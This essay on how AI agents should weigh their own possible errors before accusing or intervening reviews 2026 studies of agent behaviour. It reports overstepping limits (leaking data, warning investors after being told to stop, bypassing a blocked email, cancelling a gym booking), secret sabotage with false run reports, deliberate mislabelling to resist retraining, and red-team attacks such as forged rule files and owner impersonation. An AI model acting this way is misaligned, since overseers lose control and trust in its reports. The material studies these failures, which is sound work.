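*A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that every current frontier model it tested still conformed to the group, but mostly when the group's answer was close to the model's own. Answers far from the model's own had a negligible effect, and ten other participants rarely had more influence than five.

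An agent that has missed its exit needs to accept an answer that is the opposite of its own, and the models were least willing to accept such answers. It can still be sensible to give little weight to how many agents disagree, since ten copies of one opinion aren't worth much more than five. It is also often sensible to reject an answer that seems absurd, as the diner did with the $450 share. According to the study, a few agents could also lead a model far from its original answer in small, plausible steps. A cartel could recruit an honest seller this way, starting with a harmless exchange of price lists.

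A single dissenter can help people resist a group. In the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments, people judged the lengths of lines after hearing others agree on a wrong answer, and gave the same wrong answer about 32% of the time. When one other person gave the right answer, the rate fell to 5.5%. Soffer and colleagues tested this on the 12 open models that had followed their own group more readily than another. Without an ally, the models followed a wrong majority from their own group in 16.7% of trials. A correct ally from the same group made almost no difference (16.4%), and a correct ally from the other group made the models more likely to follow the majority (21.4%). Most of these effects disappeared when the models reasoned step by step first.

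In all of those trials the majority was wrong, so a model that ignored everybody would have scored perfectly. The experiments resemble the cell in which the agent's notes are right and everybody else is breaking the rule. They don't test the opposite cell, where the agent ought to give way.

### Noticing, saying and acting

An agent can fail at several points when its information is wrong. The marketplace agent might have an internal sign that its $10 limit is false but never mention it. It might write that the limit looks out of date but keep reporting sellers. Or it might stop reporting them for an unrelated reason, and anyone who only counted reports would mistake that for self-doubt.

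Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, measured several of these steps separately. They asked Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, about 7,200 trivia questions. They then showed it each of its answers, asked whether the answer was correct, and let it answer again. For every 1,000 questions, the results come to roughly this:

| | Model accepts its answer | Model rejects its answer |
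|---|---|---|
| Answer was right | 740 | 15 |
| Answer was wrong | 167 | 78 |

The model rejected only 2% of its right answers but accepted 68% of its wrong ones. About 84% of the answers it rejected were wrong, so its rejections are worth taking seriously. Its acceptances are much weaker evidence, since an answer's chance of being right rose only from 75.5% before the check to about 82% after the model accepted it.

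Gemma was better at finding mistakes it hadn't made than at finding its own. On a standard measure of how well it separated right answers from wrong ones, where zero is guessing, it scored 1.67 for its own answers and 2.57 for plausible wrong answers that the researchers supplied. The comparison is a little unfair, because the model's own mistakes are by definition the ones it found convincing. But an agent that judges other agents has the same disadvantage when it checks itself, so it may catch their errors while missing its own.

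At each point in a text, a language model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, that influence what it writes next. Kumaran and colleagues also trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the activations at the line break just after each answer, before the request to check it. Among the wrong answers, the probe predicted which ones the model would go on to reject with an AUROC of 0.958. The best prediction from the model's stated confidence and other outputs scored 0.715.

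In a test of whether the model uses this signal, scrambling the answer in its input almost entirely removed its ability to detect errors. Restoring only the original activations at the line break brought back about 74% of that ability.

The model changed 97% of the wrong answers that it had rejected, compared with 27% of those it had accepted. Only about a third of the changes produced the right answer, and the model's stated confidence didn't help predict which ones would. The model mostly left its right answers alone, and its overall accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. This gain is small, but asking Hu and Qu's models to double-check could make them less accurate.

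A fault alarm built from such a probe may detect what the model believes instead of what is true. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, trained probes to recognise right answers in four models with up to 14 billion parameters. In all eight comparisons, a probe trained on mathematics and tested on film trivia, or the reverse, tended to rank wrong answers that the model confidently believed above right answers that the model confidently rejected. Lu deliberately selected cases where the model misjudged its own answers, so the result doesn't show how common they are, but these are the cases in which an agent like James most needs an alarm. Somebody outside the agent still has to grade its answers, as Roush's rule requires.

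Models also say that something is wrong and then ignore it. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tested 11 models on questions they could decline to answer, with penalties for wrong answers. DeepSeek-Reasoner, the only model whose full reasoning was visible, often acknowledged that it was uncertain but rarely declined.

In Kwon's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 approved 19 requests from somebody who was only "reportedly" an administrator. In 18 of them it noted a problem before approving, such as that the clearance came from memory rather than a verified source. GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B approved such requests without ever mentioning the problem. Judged by its reasoning alone, Sonnet would have seemed far better than the other two, although all three approved the requests. Operators need to know which fault a model has, because one that overlooks the word "reportedly" needs clearer information, while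 one that notices it and approves anyway needs a stricter rule about when to stop.

An operator can't find this out by asking the agent in advance what it would do. In *The Self-Execution Benchmark*, Ezra, Weizman and Azaria (2025) asked models to predict their own behaviour, such as which words they would associate with a given word. The best model was right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These models are no longer current, but with any model it is safer to alter its notes in a test and see what it does.

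## How to act before the cause is known

Unlike researchers testing a model, an agent at work doesn't know which of its notes are false, and it usually has to act before anybody finds out. Its decision should depend on how likely it is to be wrong and how much harm each kind of mistake would do. An agent can be 85% sure that somebody is breaking a rule and still have good reason not to accuse them, if a false accusation would do enough harm.

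### The threshold for an accusation

Suppose an agent can either accuse an apparent violator or say nothing. Let p be the probability of its own error, W the cost of a wrongful accusation, and M the cost of missing a real violation. If correct decisions cost nothing, then

expected cost of accusing = p × W

expected cost of saying nothing = (1 − p) × M

Accusing is the better choice when the first figure is lower than the second, which is the case when

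p < M ÷ (M + W)

If the harm of a wrongful accusation (W) is 10 and the harm of a missed violation (M) is 5, the agent should accuse only if p, the chance that it is mistaken, is below one third. The marketplace agent was 95% sure of a violation, which put p at 5%, so it would accuse. Once its operator found that only 60% of such flags were correct, p rose to 40%, and the agent should have said nothing. Its instruction to report anyone it was at least 90% sure about would make sense if a wrongful accusation were nine times as bad as a missed violation.

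If the harms add up, the threshold is the same for a hundred accusations that all depend on one belief as for one. But W may grow faster than the number of accusations. For example, if a marketplace bans a hundred innocent sellers on the same afternoon, its customers may have nowhere to shop.

The formula also counts violations with a shared cause as real. Drivers misled by a moved sign are on the wrong side of the road, but punishing them one at a time would leave the sign where it is. An agent that suspects a shared cause should report it.

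### What a check is worth

The agent can also check before it decides. Suppose its check, like the passenger's phone, contradicts it 80% of the time when the error is its own and 4% of the time otherwise. With the same W and M, the expected losses are as follows.

| Probability of own error | Best choice without the check | Cost without the check | Cost with the check | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
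| 1% | Accuse | 0.10 | 0.10 | None |
| 5% | Accuse | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| 20% | Accuse | 2.00 | 0.56 | 1.44 |
| 40% | Say nothing | 3.00 | 0.92 | 2.08 |
| 80% | Say nothing | 1.00 | 1.00 | None |

In the 20% row, the agent will still accuse somebody wrongly if it is at fault and the check misses this (0.2 × 0.2 × 10 = 0.40). It will miss a real violation if the check mistakenly contradicts it (0.8 × 0.04 × 5 = 0.16). These expected losses total 0.56, so the check is worth making if making it adds a loss of less than 1.44.

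In the top and bottom rows, the check is worth nothing because neither result would change what the agent does. This is a problem for an overconfident agent, which will calculate that there is no point in checking if it puts p at 1% when its record justifies 20%.

### What to check first

It makes sense for the agent to start with the easiest checks. It should first re-read the rule, then test its clock, location and memory against a source it doesn't control, and then ask somebody with authority over the rule.

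Suppose, with invented figures, that p, the probability that the agent is wrong, is 40%. When the agent is wrong, it has misread the rule 20% of the time and is mistaken about its situation 50% of the time. In the other 30% of cases, somebody has changed the rule without publishing it. If the agent rereads the rule and finds that it had understood it correctly, p falls to 35%. If its clock, location and memory also turn out to be correct, p falls to 17%, which is below the threshold of one third.

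Re-reading the rule might have helped the vending machine agent that thought ten days without sales meant failure. The second check would have helped Gemini when it refused to believe the date. But neither check would reveal that the police had reversed a carriageway an hour ago, so the agent may still need to ask. Asking comes last because it takes a person's time and because the person can answer more easily once the agent has ruled out simpler mistakes. If the planned action is dangerous or permanent, the agent should ask even when the first two checks support it.

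An agent has to notice that a situation is beyond its competence before it can ask for help. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) uses a scale of autonomy on which a level 3 agent recognises such situations and hands over to a person. The paper places the agents it tested at level 2, because they could send emails and manage files but could not reliably tell when to defer. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make these agents misbehave.

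One of the attacks shows that even re-reading the rule can fail. An agent called Ash followed a written "constitution" that an outsider could edit. The outsider added a list of "banned members" with alleged offences such as violence, and asked Ash to enforce it. Ash removed the people on the list from the chat server, including one of the researchers. Re-reading the document would only have confirmed the bans, so Ash needed to find out who had added them.

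### Circular checks

In another test, a researcher emailed two agents, Doug and Mira, and pretended to be their owner, Andy. He wrote that an impostor had taken over Andy's email and his account on Discord, a chat service, and asked the agents to ignore the "fake Andy". Both agents suspected a trick and rightly refused.

Their way of confirming it was much worse. They asked the Discord account whether it was really Andy, and it replied, "I am still me, your creator." Andy and someone who had stolen his account would be about equally likely to say this, so the reply should not have changed their suspicions. The agents then compared notes, and one praised the "good redundancy" of both catching the trick. But both had relied on the same account, so the second opinion added little to the first.

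The sender offered to prove his identity with a photograph or by answering questions. Doug objected that the sender controlled those methods and so would decide what counted as proof. The objection was sound, but it applied equally to the Discord account, which the supposed thief controlled. Shapira and colleagues point out that, under the agents' reasoning, an owner who really had lost his accounts could not regain their trust.

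A better check would have used a contact that neither claimant controlled, such as a colleague of Andy's or a phone number he had registered in advance. Agents often have no such contact, so the operator has to arrange one before anything goes wrong. In the meantime, Doug and Mira could have refused any irreversible order from either claimant.

An agent can also reason in a circle without consulting anyone. In *Trilemma*, Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) had AI agents divide up work for employees of a simulated company. Two employees had privately said they wouldn't work with a colleague called Bob. Among the agents running on openly downloadable models, 135 tried to respect this wish, and 107 of those gave false or misleading reasons, for example that their employee was better suited to the other task. In their reasoning, agents often acknowledged evidence against their claims and still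 concluded that the claims weren't false.

An agent that has already decided a seller is guilty could easily pass its own check in the same way. It would help if the agent wrote down, before running the check, which result would change its mind, and let someone else interpret the result.

### Wrongful reports and unauthorised interventions

The vending machine agent's appeal to the FBI and Anthropic's early Petri tests, in which models reported harmless conduct, both date from 2025. The 2026 evidence covers stronger models but mostly concerns a different failing, in which a model has good grounds for suspicion but exceeds its authority.

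In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) used Petri to put models into simulated workplaces. In one scenario, an AI company seemed to be exaggerating the safety of a new model. Across 13 models with 20 runs each, the agent sent confidential information outside the company without permission in 9 of 260 runs. Three of the nine came from Claude Opus 4.7, and no other model did it more than once.

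Models intervened much more often in a second scenario, set inside a company. The agent had objected to an experiment that would remove another model's ability to withdraw its consent, and the project lead had overruled the objection. Gemini 3.1 Pro blocked or altered the experiment in 19 of 20 runs, 11 times in secret. In one of the secret cases, it replaced the experiment's key data with zeros and reported a normal run, reasoning that the team would restart the job if it cancelled it openly. Most of the other models intervened in at least a quarter of their runs, but they usually told the team what they had done.

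These rates don't predict how often models will do this in practice, because the researchers searched for scenarios that produced failures. But the secret interventions would be especially harmful if the agent were wrong, because a team that thinks its experiment succeeded has no reason to look for a problem. If the team knew the agent had stopped the experiment, it could find out why and correct any mistake.

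A third scenario involved Marcus, the founder of a failed start-up, who had paid himself $35,000 and was about to give his investors a misleading figure for how much money remained. In one run, GPT-5.5 sent the figure out for him, then found stronger evidence of fraud and passed details from his laptop to the company's lawyer. Marcus told it to stop, but it later warned the investors too. The fraud was real in this scenario, but Lynch and colleagues argue that refusing further help is safer, since the model could be mistaken about its user's guilt and can't take back what it has leaked.

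In one real case, a volunteer who maintains the software library matplotlib rejected an AI agent's code, and the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. The agent may have mistaken an ordinary rejection for unfair treatment.

Other people can also plant an accusation. A researcher in the *Agents of Chaos* study impersonated Ash's owner and falsely told Ash that a man was threatening violence. Ash emailed a warning to everyone on its mailing list and tried to post one on a social network for AI agents. The post failed only because the network had suspended Ash's account for an unrelated reason.

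Agents can also file false reports to remove competitors. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, half the agents in each simulation were "good" and half were "bad", and the simplest system removed any agent that another agent reported. The researchers had trained some of the bad agents on unrelated harmful material, such as poor medical advice, but had not taught them to misuse reports. These agents still filed false reports against competitors in the social media and chatbot simulations, where good agents were removed almost as fast as bad ones. In a fishing simulation, their reports were mostly accurate, presumably because competitors who overfished really left them fewer fish.

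The researchers' best system kept a reliability score for each agent and raised the penalty for repeated false reports. It halved the share of good agents removed while catching the same share of bad ones. This resembles Roush's rule, except that someone other than the reporter applies it.

### What the developers ask of their models

In the passages that Lynch and colleagues quote, Anthropic's constitution for Claude says a model that sees reason to depart from its operator's or users' wishes should prefer the most cautious action available, such as raising concerns or declining to continue. It also warns that a model may persuade itself, through a series of plausible steps, that an unusual action is justified.

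OpenAI is more categorical. The clause that applied to GPT-5.5's warning to the investors forbids models from "acting as an enforcer of laws or morality", and gives whistleblowing and vigilantism as examples. A model asked to help with something illegal should refuse. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), models should also take extra care with actions that are hard to reverse, such as sending an email or deleting a file. By default, instructions found in a document or a tool's output have no authority, which would have been a useful precaution against a forged list of bans.

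OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives a reason for this restraint. The company aims to benefit humanity, but it doesn't want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. If OpenAI trained them to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, it would be making moral judgments for everyone who uses them.

Microsoft published a 37-page draft code of conduct for AI models in September 2026. The code is meant to keep people in meaningful control and to guide the development of models from 2027, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026).

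Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules are stricter than the threshold formula, which would allow any accusation with a low enough p. One reason is that the agent has to estimate p with the same world model that may be wrong. Another is that a model with many users can make many false accusations even if it rarely suspects an honest person. Suppose a model works for a million businesspeople, 100 of whom are committing fraud. It correctly suspects 90 of them, but it also suspects one in a thousand of its honest users, or about 1,000 people. If it accused everyone it suspected, around 92% of its accusations would be false. The evidence might look convincing to the model in every case, but its developer can see that most of the accusations would be wrong.

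### When stopping does harm

Before an agent tries to work out who is wrong, it should look for an action that would be acceptable whatever the answer. The *Model Spec* tells a model to default to inaction when two of its highest-level principles conflict. This is usually safe for a chatbot, but a driver has no equally safe way to do nothing. If James stops in his lane, somebody may hit him, whoever is on the wrong side. He should slow down and move to the hard shoulder, and he doesn't need to estimate p to know this, because cars are coming towards him either way. The Berkeley robot did something similar when it kept further away from people it couldn't predict.

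Stopping can also leave a job half done. An agent that stops while moving a hospital's records to a new database could leave both copies incomplete. In one case in *Agents of Chaos*, an agent that had to protect a secret disabled its entire email client because it had no tool for deleting a single message. It lost the use of its email without making sure the secret was gone.

An agent can decline to do its own part and still leave the decision with the people in charge. If it puts a hold on a colleague's experiment, it has overruled them. A needless hold can do harm, which the agent should count as part of W.

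How long the agent should wait for an answer depends on how much harm the delay does. In the earlier example, with p at 20%, the check was worth 1.44. If each minute of delay does 0.1 of harm, the agent should wait at most about 14 minutes. After that, it should take the action with the lowest expected harm, or preferably one it can later undo.

Taraz and colleagues describe a case from August 2026 in which an agent ignored this last point. A man asked whether his agent could move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent did so by cancelling another member's booking, which he hadn't asked it to do. It used an unsecured connection to the gym's system and couldn't restore the booking.

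### Reporting without a verdict

An agent that isn't sure enough to accuse anyone can still report what it saw. When Claude 3.5 Haiku found no goods in its inventory, it could have written that it had paid on a certain date and that the inventory was empty at eight in the morning, then asked when to expect the delivery. Both statements would have been true whether the supplier was a fraud or the agent had looked too early.

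A report like this does less harm if the agent is wrong. Suppose the report is just as likely to stop a real violation, but W falls from 10 to 1 because a mistaken report wastes at most a few minutes of somebody's time. The threshold rises from one third to five sixths, so the marketplace agent with p at 40% should send the report rather than accuse the seller.

To be useful, the report should include the rule the agent relied on and where it found it, the agent's own location and time, and the checks it has made. These details let the reader discover an error that the agent can't see. The report should go to someone who can investigate, not to a mailing list. Sending too many also has a drawback, since a person who receives a thousand needless reports may stop reading them.

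In another of the *Agents of Chaos* cases, the same researcher separately asked Doug and Mira to move a file. Doug refused and Mira agreed. When they compared notes, Doug told Mira that the researcher had asked for "the exact same thing", a fact she couldn't have known. Doug also warned her that this was social engineering, an attempt to trick them, which was only an interpretation. Mira could use the fact without accepting the interpretation. She explained why she had trusted the researcher and asked their owner what he thought.

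Accurate reporting is harder when the agent dislikes what its report will lead to. Lynch and colleagues showed models transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and asked whether Sonnet had followed its operator's instructions. The correct label was plainly "non-compliant", but when Claude Mythos Preview was told that this label would help to train such refusals out of future models, it gave the wrong label 85.6% of the time. When it was told that the "compliant" label would have that effect instead, it gave the wrong label 16.7% of the time.

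Models from other companies gave the wrong label far less often, although the researchers had chosen transcripts about issues that Claude models tend to care about. The models did much better when they could decline to give a label. Mythos Preview's rate of wrong labels fell to 4.4%, but Sonnet 4.6's was still 26.7%. An agent may decline to help with something it thinks is wrong, but if it changes the facts in its report, nobody else can judge whether it was right.

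Until the agent knows the cause, it should usually keep to the rule as it understands it, because doing so does little harm if the rule turns out not to apply. An agent that asks for a patient's permission unnecessarily wastes a minute. The objectors among DeepMind's agents could refuse to submit false proofs without knowing why the others submitted them. But keeping to the rule isn't always the cautious choice. James is following the rule as he understands it by staying on his side of the motorway, and if he has missed an exit, he endangers people every minute he continues.

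### Whether caution protects wrongdoers

One could object that this approach helps wrongdoers, since a cartel would benefit from an agent that checks its clock, files a neutral report and waits. In the scenario about the exaggerated safety result, a Claude Opus 4.5 agent called Atlas had a legitimate concern. It had found an older test of many-shot jailbreaking, a way of getting past a model's safeguards by filling a single prompt with example dialogues. The new model had failed the test with 15 examples, and the company was about to say that it could resist 150. Atlas raised this with the evaluations lead, the team leader and finally the company's leadership, who replied that they had seen the files and were confident in the result.

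Atlas accepted the decision. Then the company released the model, the evaluations lead resigned, and the folder with the older test disappeared. Atlas tried to email outside auditors, but the system blocked the message. Atlas then gave the evidence to a frightened junior employee and helped her word a question about the test, which she posted in a channel shared with safety researchers at other labs. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) reports that the lead researcher thought these findings showed serious gaps in control and accountability. But if Atlas had stopped when its leaders told it to, the misleading result would have stood.

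The threshold formula supports the objection up to a point. If missing a violation does 1,000 units of harm and a wrongful accusation does 10, the agent should accuse even when it is 99% likely to be wrong. But someone who had invented a violent threat used this kind of argument on Ash. Anyone who wants to use an agent against an innocent person has a strong reason to exaggerate M, so an agent that skips its checks whenever the stakes sound high enough is easy to manipulate.

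A cautious agent also doesn't have to help. Marcus's lawyer had told him not to send the investors any figure until she had signed it off, and she planned to calculate it from the bank statements. If the agent had refused to send the notice or alter the records, she would have had a good chance of finding the payment herself. Across 13 models, agents tampered with the records in 119 of 260 runs. In this scenario, a simple refusal would have prevented much of the harm without the agent having to investigate or expose anyone.

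If an agent only refuses, some wrongdoers will get away with things that a bolder agent would have prevented. Developers and operators can reduce this harm by giving agents an approved way to reach someone outside the suspect's control, such as an auditor who can question the agents. When Atlas gave the junior employee a list of options, the first was to wait for the auditors to interview Atlas.
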